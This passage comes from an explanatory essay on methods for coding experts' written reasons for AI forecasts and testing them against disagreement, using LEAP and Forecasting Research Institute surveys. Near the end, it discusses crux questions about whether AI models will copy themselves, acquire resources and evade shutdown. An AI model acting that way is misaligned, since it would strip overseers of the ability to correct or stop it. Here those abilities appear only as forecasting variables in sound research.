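The expected disagreement is the probability that two labels drawn at random from all the coders' pooled labels would differ. In the "slow adoption" example, 80 of the 200 labels are "yes" and 120 are "no", so the expected disagreement is 2 × 80 × 120 / (200 × 199) = 0.482. The observed disagreement is 0.20, which makes alpha 0.59, almost the same as kappa.

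Alpha is more flexible, however, because it works with any number of coders and with gaps in the data, while Cohen's kappa compares two coders at a time. If coders rate how important a reason was on a scale, alpha can also count two close ratings as a smaller disagreement than two distant ones. With either measure, researchers should report a figure for each code, since a good average can hide a code that coders apply inconsistently.

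### Language models as coders

Coding thousands of rationales by hand takes months, so researchers increasingly give the work to language models. In *Scalable Delphi*, for example, GPT-5.5 labeled 1,862 rationales. Recent tests suggest the best models can follow a codebook about as well as trained human assistants.

In *Are LLMs Reliable Coders of Communication Content in Economic Experiments?*, Baranski, Cooper and Lee (2026) compared how three research assistants and three language models coded messages that participants had written in three published experiments. The assistants and models received the same instructions. Each model coded all the messages five times. For each item, the researchers took each model's most frequent answer, then the majority answer of the three models.

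Because human coders can make mistakes, the study used disagreement between people as a benchmark for the models. It compared new assistants' codes with the models' codes and with those from the original studies. Agreement, measured by average kappa, was higher between the assistants and the models (0.750) than between the assistants and the original coders (0.682). The models' codes also led to the same main conclusions as the published papers, at less than a fifth of the assistants' cost.

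Hudde and Taflinger instead used their own coding of the survey answers as the standard. The most advanced models matched it more closely than two master's students did, and improved further after receiving 200 coded answers as examples. This is good evidence that models can apply a researcher's scheme, but it doesn't show that the scheme captures what respondents meant.

Both tests used easier material than the reasons experts give for AI forecasts. The answers about dating averaged 15 words, far fewer than LEAP's expert rationales, and took no technical knowledge to understand. Three weaknesses could matter more for expert forecasts.

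One problem is shorthand. In the economic experiments, groups of participants developed their own abbreviations, which the assistants understood but the models systematically misread. Explaining the abbreviations in the prompt largely fixed the problem, but someone had to find them first. Baranski and colleagues therefore recommend that people code part of the data and look for expressions that the models misinterpret. In an AI survey, "no takeoff before 2040" might mean that AI won't suddenly accelerate its own development before then, or only that sales will grow slowly.

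Models also have trouble with hedged statements. Kucuk and colleagues had three models place 6,858 quotations on a seven-level scale. Alpha was 0.76 overall but only 0.16 for quotations in the three middle levels. Some of this drop is arithmetical, because texts that all belong near the middle differ little and leave less variation for coders to agree about. Even so, models would probably have the same difficulty coding a forecaster's statement that current methods "may get us most of the way" under "need for a new breakthrough". Human coders might struggle with it too. In Baranski and colleagues' experiments, the models and assistants tended to disagree about messages on which the assistants disagreed among themselves.

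The third weakness is that models make similar mistakes. Baranski and colleagues found that running the same model again added almost nothing and that adding different models helped only modestly. They attribute this to shared biases. High agreement among three models is therefore weaker evidence than high agreement among three people who learned the codebook separately.

Keyword searches take even less effort, but they seem to work badly for coding reasons. At The Geneva Learning Foundation, a keyword program and a language model coded the same sample of texts, and their agreement had a kappa below 0.6 for 15 of the 19 codes. Revising the codebook and coding everything again didn't change that. For 13 codes, the keyword program found fewer cases than the model. A keyword search could easily miss "regulation" in the sentence "Brussels will never allow it", for example.

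Random errors usually make a real link between reasons and forecasts look weaker. Errors that depend on who wrote the text are more dangerous because they can make a link appear where there is none. According to Sadki, *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis Can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2025) found errors of this kind. The tested models' coding differed systematically from that of human coders, and the models' errors correlated with characteristics of the people who wrote the text.

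Coding errors that differ between groups can distort the results of AI surveys because forecasts can also vary by region. In the AI Impacts surveys, respondents educated in Asia gave earlier dates than others. Suppose that 40% of each group think AI needs a new breakthrough, and that a model detects this reason in 90% of the texts that give it when the writer is a native English speaker, but in only 60% when the writer is not. If, for simplicity, everyone educated in Asia is a non-native speaker and everyone else is a native speaker, the model will record the reason for 24% of the Asian-educated group and 36% of the others. The reason will then seem to be associated with later dates, although both groups hold it equally often.

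Researchers can check whether the model codes some kinds of rationales less accurately than others, which an overall kappa won't show. They can have people code a random sample blind, then compare the model's errors across professions, regions, native and non-native speakers, and short and long rationales. They should also compare its errors for early and late forecasters, since differences there affect the result most directly.

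### Comparing high and low forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute reports rationales in a different way. It divides panelists by their forecasts and then describes what people in the high and low groups tend to say. These are some of the contrasts that Murphy and colleagues report for FrontierMath:

| Theme | People with high forecasts | People with low forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Time to think | Letting models work longer on each problem will bring large gains | This won't overcome the models' basic limits |
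| Training data | Companies will have or generate enough | Good mathematical data is scarce |
| Current methods | Math suits them, because a computer can check most answers | Advanced math needs creativity that they lack |
| Incentives | Math is useful for research, so companies will keep investing | Companies may not find it worthwhile |

This is a good way to find out what the arguments are about, and the quotations in the report let readers judge them directly. But the summaries use words such as "often" and "many", so readers can't tell whether a reason came from 80% of the high group and 10% of the low group, or from 30% and 25%.

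The institute has described in more detail how it selected rationales for a related survey on AI and the US economy. It called the top quarter of forecasts high, the middle half medium and the bottom quarter low. For economic growth in 2030, "high" meant above 3% and "low" meant below 2%. The high, medium and low groups contained 17, 68 and 14 rationales respectively. The high and low groups each held less than a quarter of the total, probably because many people answered exactly 2% or 3%. A language model scored the rationales for argument quality, clarity, comprehension and supporting evidence. The institute then published the three highest-scoring rationales in each group, leaving out any that detection software flagged as mostly AI-generated.

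A well-argued rationale may not be typical. Two of the three published rationales for high growth say that businesses will take time to adopt AI, a point one might expect mainly from people with low forecasts. The three for low growth focus on other obstacles, such as weak demand, reduced immigration and climate change. Nine texts are too few to show whether the groups really differ over slow adoption.

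Comparing the rationales of high and low forecasters differs from blind coding mainly in the order of the steps. Blind coders label every rationale before researchers bring in the forecasts. In a comparison, whoever writes the summary already knows which group each text belongs to and is looking for a contrast. The writer may therefore pay less attention to reasons that both groups share, and may read an ambiguous sentence as an argument for one side.

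Grouping people by forecast can also hide disagreement within a group. The Forecasting Research Institute found one such disagreement, over whether the data center boom was a bubble. A single summary of high forecasters' views could combine two that are incompatible.

The two methods work well together. Coders could use the FrontierMath themes as a draft codebook and apply it blind to new rationales from the whole panel, including the middle half that the contrast leaves out.

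## Measuring disagreement and testing coded reasons against it

Once coders have labeled the rationales, researchers can check whether experts who gave different reasons also gave different forecasts. They first need to measure the disagreement. Two experts who forecast 20% and 30% disagree sharply if each is sure of their forecast to within one percentage point, but barely disagree if each thinks any value from 5% to 60% is possible.

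### Separating disagreement from uncertainty

Suppose researchers pick an expert at random and then pick one outcome from the range that expert considers possible, choosing likelier outcomes more often. If they repeat this many times, the results form a pooled distribution, which reflects both the experts' disagreement and their individual uncertainty. The law of total variance separates the two. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation.)

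total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means

The average of the experts' own variances measures within-expert uncertainty, and the variance of their means measures between-expert disagreement.

For example, suppose three experts forecast the share of work hours that AI will assist. Their means are 10%, 20% and 30%, and each has a standard deviation of 8 points. Each expert's variance is 8 × 8 = 64, so the average is also 64. The panel's mean is 20, so the variance of the experts' means is (100 + 0 + 100) / 3 = 66.7. The total variance is 64 + 66.7 = 130.7, of which 49% comes from the experts' individual uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between them.

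The percentages can change even when the three means stay equally far apart. If each expert's standard deviation doubled to 16 points, the average variance would rise to 256 and disagreement's share of the total variance would fall to 21%. Researchers should therefore publish the two variances along with the percentages.

LEAP's results are close to those in the example. Across all the questions that let experts express uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues found that uncertainty made up 49% of the variation in expert forecasts and disagreement made up 51%. The split varied somewhat between questions:

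| Quantity | Year | Uncertainty | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 2025 | 65% | 35% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 2030 | 53% | 47% |
| Ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars | 2027 and 2030 | 53% | 47% |
| Sales of new drugs that AI discovered | 2027 and 2030 | 41% | 59% |
| Sales of new drugs that AI discovered | 2040 | 48% | 52% |

For work hours, the pooled standard deviation grew from 5.7 points for 2025 to 22 points for 2030. Combined with the percentages in the table, these figures imply that the standard deviation of the experts' means grew from about 3 points to 15, while a typical expert's own standard deviation grew from about 5 points to 16. On this question, disagreement between experts grew faster than their individual uncertainty as they forecast further ahead.

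Among members of the public, disagreement made up 63% of the variation. Their ranges were narrow compared with the distance between their forecasts, though one might expect wider ranges from people who know less about AI. Many of them were probably too confident, since their forecasts can't all be right.

Differences between experts make up 51% of the variation. Statisticians often say that disagreement "explains" this share, but the figure doesn't show why the experts disagree. Reasons that distinguish one expert from another can account for at most this 51%. If a set of codes accounted for 30% of the disagreement, it would account for about 15% of the total variation.

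Reasons might also help explain why some experts are more uncertain than others. One LEAP panelist felt torn between the story that AI is overhyped and will run out of good training data and the story that people wrongly think of intelligence as uniquely human. An expert who takes both stories seriously will probably give a wider range than one who believes only one of them. Researchers could test this by comparing the codes with the width of each expert's range as well as with the forecast itself.

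### What the split assumes

LEAP's panelists gave three quantiles for each quantity, so Murphy and colleagues had to assume a shape for the rest of the distribution to calculate a variance. They fitted a beta distribution to quantities with both an upper and a lower limit, such as percentages, and a gamma distribution to quantities with only one limit. Half of each expert's probability lies below the 25th percentile or above the 75th, where the experts gave no answers and the shape depends on the assumption. Murphy and colleagues warn that their results may be less reliable there.

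The choice of distribution can matter a lot, because variance gives extra weight to extreme values. Suppose an expert gives quantiles of 13.3, 20 and 26.7. A normal distribution that passes through these points has a variance of 100. A Laplace distribution that passes through them has a variance of 189, because it has a sharper peak and thicker tails. If every expert's range is this wide and the variance of the experts' means is 100, then for the same set of answers, disagreement makes up 50% of the total variance under the normal distribution but only 35% under the Laplace.

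Evidence from the 2023 AI Impacts survey suggests that poor fits mostly affect the tails. Adamczewski found that when a gamma distribution could not match a respondent's answers at 10%, 50% and 90%, it tended to match two of them well and miss the third, which was always the 10% or 90% answer. This error leaves the middle of a forecast roughly right but makes the expert look more or less certain than they were. LEAP's researchers used less extreme quantiles and a different fitting method, so their errors may be smaller. Describing their result as "roughly half" would still be safer than relying on the difference between 49% and 51%.

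Two simpler measures that don't require a fitted curve support that description. For work hours in 2030, the middle half of the experts' median forecasts ran from 9% to 30%. The experts' median answers for the 25% and 75% quantiles were 9% and 28%. The range between experts was therefore about as wide as the range a typical expert gave.

Organizers can avoid fitted curves by asking experts to divide their probability among several outcomes. LEAP did this for AI's impact on society by 2040, with levels from 5 (a commercially successful product) to 10 (an event as important as the rise of humans). Researchers can calculate each expert's mean and variance directly from the answers if they treat the levels as evenly spaced.

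LEAP's organizers asked this question in the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the experts' average rose by only 0.20 levels, from 7.86 to 8.06, but 15% of participants moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. Some of them were presumably responding to new evidence, but some of the movement may be noise, since people rarely give exactly the same number when they answer a difficult question twice.

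Noise in experts' answers limits how much of the spread any set of beliefs could explain. Suppose experts answered the same question twice in one week, with no relevant news in between, and the two sets of answers correlated at 0.7. Only about 70% of the variance in either set would then be stable, so lasting beliefs about AI could explain no more than that. Few surveys repeat a question this way, so researchers usually don't know the limit.

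### Single probabilities and divided panels

A comparable split isn't possible for a yes-or-no question, because each expert gives a single probability with no range around it. Someone who has studied the subject for years and someone who knows nothing about it may both answer 50%.

Researchers could still apply the formula to probabilities by counting the event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Each expert's own variance would then be p × (1 − p), where p is the expert's probability. But this variance depends only on the forecast, so it doesn't measure how sure the expert is of that forecast. If eight experts gave 10%, 20% and so on up to 80%, this method would attribute only 21% of the variance to disagreement, however sure each of them was.

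For such questions, it makes more sense to explain just the spread of the probabilities. On LEAP's question of whether AI will solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, a quarter of experts gave 30% or less and another quarter gave 81% or more. The bottom tenth gave 15% or less and the top tenth gave at least 95%.

A variance also can't show whether a panel has split into camps. When Adamczewski plotted the probabilities that AI researchers gave to the full automation of labor by 2080 and by 2100, one large group was near zero and another near 100%. The probabilities for machines that can do every task were not so strongly divided. If a panel has two camps, researchers should look for a belief that one camp holds and the other rejects. If the forecasts are spread evenly, the disagreement more likely comes from several reasons that each move the forecast a little.

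When experts answer with dates, a single answer of "100 million years" would dominate the variance. Researchers can instead use the experts' rank order or the logarithm of the number of years until the event. On a logarithmic scale, the difference between 10 and 20 years counts as much as the difference between 50 and 100.

### Testing one code

Suppose eight experts estimate the probability that AI will outperform professionals in every non-physical occupation by 2040. Coders who haven't seen the forecasts record whether each expert gave two reasons, that AI needs a new breakthrough and that AI will speed up AI research. This is an invented example:

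| Expert | Forecast | Needs a new breakthrough | AI speeding up AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | Yes | No |
| B | 20% | Yes | No |
| C | 30% | No | No |
| D | 40% | Yes | Yes |
| E | 50% | No | Yes |
| F | 60% | Yes | No |
| G | 70% | No | Yes |
| H | 80% | No | Yes |

The average forecast is 45%, and the variance is 525. The four experts who think AI needs a new breakthrough average 32.5%, while the other four average 57.5%, a gap of 25 percentage points.

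Replacing each forecast with the average of that expert's group shows how much of the variance the code accounts for. Every value is then 12.5 points from the overall average, so the variance is 12.5 × 12.5, or about 156. The code accounts for 156 of the 525 units, or 30%. The remaining 70% is variation among experts in the same group. Expert F, for example, thinks AI needs a new breakthrough but still gives a probability of 60%.

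With only eight experts, a code could easily account for 30% of a disagreement by chance. If the code had nothing to do with the forecasts, every group of four experts would have been equally likely to be the ones who mentioned it. There are 70 ways to choose four people from eight, and 14 of them produce a gap of at least 25 points in either direction. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large by chance, is therefore 14/70, or 0.20. Researchers usually require a value below 0.05. Listing every possible split would take too long for larger panels, so researchers instead shuffle the codes at random thousands of times.

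A panel of eight is too small for a p-value of 0.20 to show that the reason is irrelevant. By the usual approximation, a code that really accounts for 30% of the variance would produce a significant result four times out of five in a panel of about 24. A code that accounts for 5% would need about 155 experts. LEAP's first three surveys had 339, which is enough to detect reasons that explain only a small part of the disagreement. But coding mistakes usually make a code seem to explain less than it does, so a code applied inconsistently would need a larger panel.

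### Testing several codes together

An expert usually has more than one reason, and reasons often occur together. Regression is a standard way to estimate how much the forecast changes with each reason when the others stay the same. The regression that best fits the eight forecasts is:

forecast = 40 − 13.3 × (needs a new breakthrough) + 23.3 × (AI speeding up AI research)

Each reason counts as 1 if the expert gave it and 0 if not. The gap for "needs a new breakthrough" has shrunk from 25 points to 13, because three of the four experts who gave this reason did not mention AI speeding up research, and experts who did mention it tended to give higher forecasts.

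"AI speeding up AI research" alone accounts for 43% of the variance. The two codes together account for 49% rather than 73% (30% plus 43%), because about 24 percentage points are shared between them. The regression gives no way to attribute that shared variance to one reason or the other. Researchers reporting how important each reason is should therefore give both the share of variance it accounts for alone and the share it adds to the other codes.

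The smaller gap may understate how much a reason matters. Suppose some experts expect AI to contribute little to AI research because they think current methods need a breakthrough. Their doubts about current methods then lower their forecasts partly by reducing how much they expect AI to contribute. A regression that includes codes for both reasons removes this indirect effect and makes the doubts about current methods look less important than they are. Researchers need to decide in advance which reasons they think depend on which others, because they usually can't tell this from the data alone.

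Adding codes also makes them appear to explain more of the disagreement than they do. On average, codes assigned at random explain a share of the variance equal to the number of codes divided by one less than the number of people. Two random codes for eight people would therefore explain an average of 29% of the variance, and seven different ones would generally explain all of it. With 200 experts, 20 random codes would appear to explain about 10% of the disagreement.

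Testing many codes has a similar effect. If researchers test 20 codes that are unrelated to the forecasts, about one will probably pass the 0.05 threshold by chance. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 20 codes would need a p-value below 0.0025. In the eight-person example, even the most extreme split, with the four lowest forecasters in one group, has a p-value of 0.029, which is above the corrected threshold of 0.025 for just two tests.

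Researchers can test the codes more directly by using them to predict the forecasts of experts left out of the calculation. In the example, they could leave out one expert at a time and predict that person's forecast from the average of the others in the same group. They could then compare this with a prediction that ignores the code and uses the average of all seven remaining experts. Using "needs a new breakthrough" reduces the squared error by only 4%. Most of the apparent 30% came from fitting the group averages to the same eight people used to test them.

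In a large survey, researchers can hold back a fifth of the panel instead of one person. They should keep each person's rationales together when splitting the data, because each LEAP panelist writes many. If a habitually pessimistic expert's rationales appear in both the fitting data and the held-back data, a statistical model may link that expert's favorite arguments to pessimistic forecasts. Its predictions would then depend partly on who wrote the rationale, not just on the reasons given.

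### Differences between professions

Professional background could also create a misleading link between reasons and forecasts. If economists tend to mention slow adoption and also give low forecasts for some other reason, mentioning slow adoption will be associated with low forecasts even if that consideration affects nobody's answer. Researchers can add profession to the regression, which in effect compares experts within the same profession.

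LEAP compared six pairs of professions on 68 forecasts, and 32 of the 408 comparisons showed a significant difference. If the 408 tests were independent, chance alone would produce 32 or more significant results only about 1% of the time, which would suggest some real differences. But the 68 forecasts come from 14 questions, with several dates and quantiles for each, so one chance difference in how two groups answered a question could produce several significant results.

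Murphy and colleagues note that comparisons between professions have less statistical power because the groups are smaller. With about 70 people in each of two groups, a test would have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of nearly half a standard deviation, and could easily miss smaller ones. But even a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups of equal size would account for only about 6% of the variance in their forecasts, so nearly all of the disagreement would be within professions.

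Comparisons with superforecasters and the public gave clearer differences:

| Group compared with experts | No significant difference | Expects less progress | Expects more progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 69% of forecasts | 26% | 4% |
| Public | 9% of forecasts | 71% | 21% |

The public's figures look far more distinctive than the superforecasters', partly because there are about 1,400 members of the public and only 60 superforecasters, so a much smaller difference from the experts is statistically significant. A measure that does not depend on group size shows a smaller contrast between the two groups. If experts and members of the public were paired at random, the share of pairs in which the expert expected faster progress would be 16 percentage points higher than the share in which the member of the public did. For experts and superforecasters, the difference is 9.8 points.

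Which group gives the higher forecast also depends on the question. The median superforecaster expected self-driving cars to provide 8% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median expert expected 20%. But superforecasters expected drugs discovered by AI to make up 45% of the sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, while experts expected 25%. Greater skepticism about AI among superforecasters therefore can't explain both differences. Their reasons must differ from one question to another, which supports coding and testing each question separately.

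### What studies have tested

Very few studies have tested whether experts' reasons predict their forecasts about AI. No published survey seems to have had coders label a panel's reasons without seeing the forecasts, then reported how much of the disagreement those labels accounted for in a regression.

LEAP comes closest to testing experts' reasons against their disagreement, because it has thousands of rationales along with the forecasts they explain. But Murphy and colleagues do not report how well the arguments in those rationales predict the forecasts. After finding few differences between professions, they wrote that they planned to study what drives experts' disagreement as the project continues.

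They did test one personal characteristic among members of the public, comparing participants' accuracy in earlier forecasting studies, where they had taken part in any, with their forecasts about AI. People with worse records tended to expect faster progress in drug discovery, mathematics, electricity use and self-driving cars, but less AI investment and less use of AI companions. All the correlations were between −0.2 and 0.27. Squaring the largest gives about 0.07, so even there past accuracy would account for only about 7% of the variation in how participants ranked.

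In another partial test, Müller and Bostrom found that the research approaches experts favored did not predict the dates they forecast. Neither result shows that experts' reasons are unimportant, because neither analysis used their rationales.

Research on rationales has mostly tried to explain accuracy. In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues analyzed rationales from forecasting tournaments, mostly about politics and economics, that a US intelligence research agency ran between 2010 and 2020. They used the first rationale each person wrote on a question and included only people who had answered at least ten questions. Software then scored each one for several features.

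One feature was whether the forecaster compared the event with similar past events. For example, a forecaster who was asked whether North Korea would launch a missile that summer might make such a comparison by mentioning when it had last done so, or might instead speculate about its leader's state of mind. To detect these comparisons, the researchers trained a program on 100 pairs of rationales, each pair containing one rationale with a comparison and one without. Other software measured how far each person weighed competing views rather than giving arguments only for one side.

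The researchers averaged each person's scores across all their questions and compared the averages with people's accuracy. The best forecasters made more comparisons with past events, wrote more about the past and weighed competing views more. Experimental training and teamwork, which improve accuracy, also made people's rationales more like those of the best forecasters.

These features describe how people reason, not what they believe. A careful forecaster who considers both sides may end up at 10% or at 90%. The study therefore doesn't explain why forecasts differ, but its method of averaging over many questions could help. It would show which experts habitually cite energy shortages or slow adoption, for instance. Researchers could then test whether those habits predict an expert's forecasts on new questions.

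### Reasons written to fit the number

Even if the coded reasons correlate strongly with forecasts and predict those of new experts, this would not show that the reasons produced the forecasts. If most experts choose a date by intuition and then look for arguments to support it, the codes will predict the dates well, but changing an expert's mind about one of the reasons will not change the date.

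Psychologists have long doubted that people know why they judge as they do. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers strongly favored the rightmost pair. None mentioned its position as a reason, and when asked whether position had mattered, nearly all said no. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices with whatever cause seems plausible, instead of observing their own thinking.

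In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Ericsson and Simon argued that people can describe the thoughts they attend to while solving a problem, but that their reports become less reliable when they reconstruct their thinking later or answer questions about causes they never attended to. Karvetski and colleagues had a similar concern about an earlier forecasting study, in which participants ticked boxes afterwards to report their methods, so the researchers looked for those methods in the forecasters' rationales instead. The rationales are better evidence of what forecasters wrote at the time, though a rationale may also serve to justify the forecast.

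Forecasters have more opportunity to reason explicitly than people choosing stockings do, and some rationales show how the expert reached a number. One LEAP panelist started from plans by Waymo, a self-driving taxi company, to have 3,500 cars by 2026. The panelist assumed that the fleet would keep growing 2.3-fold each year and calculated that it would have about 104,000 cars by the end of 2030 and provide 18% of US ride-hailing trips. The panelist then adjusted for Tesla, which might be able to deploy more cars.

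A reader can test this reasoning by changing one of the assumptions. If the fleet only doubled each year, Waymo's share in 2030 would be about 10% instead of 18%. Another panelist explained a low forecast by writing that self-driving cars had always seemed closer than they were. This may be a good reason, but a reader can't work out from it whether the forecast should be 2% or 15%. Coders could record whether each rationale contains enough information to reconstruct the number, then check whether the other codes predict forecasts better among the rationales that do. An expert may have produced even a detailed calculation to support a number they had already chosen, but the calculation still shows how the forecast should change if an assumption proves false.

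Surveys that follow the same people can show whether experts who abandon a reason also change their forecasts. Experts who wrote a reason to justify their forecast may replace a discredited argument with a new one and keep the forecast. In LEAP, 264 experts and superforecasters answered the question about AI's impact in both 2025 and 2026, so researchers could code both sets of rationales and compare changes in reasons with changes in forecasts. Comparing each person's answers over time also removes the influence of stable characteristics such as profession and temperament. But it doesn't show whether the reason or the forecast changed first, because an expert who has changed a forecast may then look for new reasons.

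### Reasons that stand in for a general outlook

Experts may sincerely hold a reason that makes no difference to their forecast. Suppose half of a panel is generally optimistic about AI and forecasts 2040, while the other half is skeptical and forecasts 2070. Of the skeptics, 70% mention energy shortages, compared with 20% of the optimists. The average forecast will be 2063 among experts who mention energy shortages and 2048 among those who don't. Energy shortages affect nobody's date despite this 15-year gap, because within each group, experts who mention them give the same date as those who don't.

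Experts on real panels aren't labeled as optimists or skeptics, but researchers can estimate each expert's outlook from answers to other questions. If mentioning energy shortages no longer predicts an expert's date after controlling for outlook, the reason probably predicted the date only because it reflected that outlook. Researchers can also check whether a reason predicts forecasts to which it should be irrelevant. Concern about the power supply might reasonably lower an expert's forecast of AI's electricity use. If experts with that concern also gave equally lower forecasts of how many people will use AI companions, the concern would look more like a sign of general skepticism.

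This correction can remove too much, because an outlook may itself rest on a reason. An expert who doubts that current methods can produce general intelligence might give low forecasts on a dozen questions because of that one belief. Removing everything the forecasts have in common would also remove the belief's effect. Apparent temperament may therefore be a single belief about AI that affects many forecasts, and a regression can't separate the two.

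### Different conclusions from the same facts

A weak correlation can also be misleading, because experts may cite the same fact and disagree about what follows from it. One LEAP panelist thought that the two and a half years since the release of ChatGPT gave no grounds for expecting rapid progress in the next five. Another thought that progress over the last three years had been immense and that highly autonomous systems could follow. A code for "recent progress" would apply to both panelists, so it would not predict their forecasts, even though their judgment of recent progress was central to both forecasts.

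Coding whether each reason points to a higher or lower forecast would separate the two experts, but mostly by recording who had the higher forecast. A more useful code would record the claim that connects the fact they cite to the forecast. For example, one expert may believe that progress will continue at the recent rate, while the other believes that the methods behind it are nearly exhausted. An expert with either belief could still give a high or low forecast for other reasons, so a link between belief and forecast would be informative.

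Measurements of AI's abilities raise the same problem. METR, which tests AI systems, ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute because experts disagreed about what such measurements imply (METR, 2025). Some think AI that can automate AI research would speed up progress enough to transform the economy, while others doubt the effects would be so dramatic. Two experts could therefore agree on how well an AI system performs on a test of research skills and still make very different forecasts. Coders could identify the reason only if the experts had written down what they thought a high score would lead to.

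## Testing a reason with conditional forecasts

Coding shows which reasons go with which forecasts, but not whether experts would change their forecasts if they gave up a reason. To ask about this directly, researchers can turn the reason into a yes-or-no question that will have a clear answer by a stated date. Each expert then says how likely a yes is, and what their main forecast would be after a yes and after a no.

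Suppose an expert gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2040 and explains that today's models don't learn from experience. The organizers ask whether a company will release a model that learns from experience by the end of 2028. The expert gives this a 30% chance and would raise the AGI forecast to 45% if it happened. The AGI forecast if it didn't happen must then be about 24%, because the two conditional forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, have to average 30%. If the expert had forecast a 30% chance of AGI in both cases, then either the question didn't capture the reason or the reason made no difference to the forecast.

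### How far one person expects to move

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a Forecasting Research Institute report, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues score such questions by their value of information, which is how far a person expects the answer to move their main forecast. An event that would change someone's mind completely still scores low if that person is almost sure it won't happen.

Simply averaging the rises and falls would not work, because they cancel out for anyone whose answers are consistent. The formula therefore measures the size of each move, whatever its direction:

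value of information = P(yes) × move after yes + P(no) × move after no

move = new × log(new / old) + (1 − new) × log((1 − new) / (1 − old))

"Old" is the current forecast, "new" is the forecast after the answer, and the logarithms are to base 10. In one of the report's examples, a person gives a 20% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. The catastrophe forecast would rise to 28% if AI does this by 2030 and fall to 15.7% if it doesn't. Measured with the formula, these changes are 0.00797 and 0.00267. Weighting them by the chance of each answer gives a value of information of 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267, or about 0.0045.

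That number means little until it is compared with the maximum, which is how much this person would learn from finding out whether the catastrophe will happen. For a forecast of 20%, the maximum is 0.217, so the question supplies 2.1% of it. For a forecast of 0.1%, the maximum is only 0.0034, because someone already nearly certain has little left to learn.

Rosenberg and colleagues used logarithms because many participants gave tiny probabilities, and a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often seemed to them more significant than one from 15% to 18%. The formula only partly reflects this judgment, since it still gives the second change a score almost nine times that of the first.

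### How far a gap is expected to shrink

A question can matter to two people without bringing them any closer. The value of discrimination measures how much less they should expect to disagree once they know the answer:

value of discrimination = gap now − (w × gap after yes + (1 − w) × gap after no)

gap = (p − q) × log(odds of p / odds of q)

Here p and q are the two people's forecasts, and the odds of p are p / (1 − p). The weight w is a compromise between their probabilities of a yes, calculated from the geometric mean of their odds. A negative result means they should expect to disagree more.

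The report's example of a nearly perfect crux concerns explosive economic growth caused by AI:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction from AI by 2100 | 1% | 40% |
| Chance of explosive growth by 2030 | 1% | 44% |
| Chance of extinction if the growth happens | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of extinction if it does not | 0.1% | 0.7% |

The two agree almost completely about what the growth would mean but disagree about whether it will happen. Learning whether it happens would remove about 99% of their disagreement, so a reason with this pattern of answers would explain the gap between them as well as any reason could.

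### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

The institute looked for such cruxes in April and May 2023, in an adversarial collaboration that followed its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In this kind of project, people with opposing views work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. The organizers recruited 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, who had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100. They also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers, whom they expected to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended many of the concerned group.

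Participants debated on an online forum and met a member of the other camp by video every two weeks. In each call they summarized the other person's view and looked for cruxes. The skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the concerned group 31. (The 50 to 100 hours that Karger later mentioned in an interview therefore describe the skeptics better.)

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

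| | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001–2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4–55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth, but not all of the change was due to the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited how governments and the public had begun to respond to AI after GPT-4's release that spring.

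Participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The organizers turned the best ideas into 33 questions that people answered in about ten minutes each, and set aside about an hour for each of four questions. All but one, on economic growth by 2070, would resolve around 2030.

Some topics turned out to be useless as cruxes, even though they come up constantly in arguments about AI and a coder would find them in many rationales. The median member of each camp would keep the same main forecast whether or not US economic growth averaged 4% a year until 2030, and whether or not the government required companies to test AI systems before release.

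Each camp's most informative question about the years to 2030 was about the opinions of people like themselves. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would halve their estimates of the risk. That question had 2.4% of the maximum value of information for the median concerned participant and none for the median skeptic. The best question for skeptics was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more, which had 1.2% of the maximum value.

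Forecasters can sensibly watch for a change of mind among respected colleagues, who would presumably have learned something. But this crux explains little about the disagreement, because it doesn't identify what the colleagues would have learned. The camps' other leading cruxes were more specific and hardly overlapped. The concerned group would respond to a solution to the alignment problem or a war between major powers, and the skeptics to new technologies capable of killing everyone.

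### The best crux and what it was worth

The question that did most to bring the camps together asked whether METR or a similar organization would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation. There were 121 ways to pair a skeptic with a concerned participant, and for 49 of them some version of this question was the strongest crux. The report works through the pair with the median result, under the aliases Blake and Yael:

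| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that METR finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk if METR finds them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if it does not | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The compromise probability of a yes is 22%, so the expected difference is 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points. The best crux in the study is therefore expected to narrow a 22.7-point gap by about one point. On the logarithmic measure, it removes 5.35% of the disagreement.

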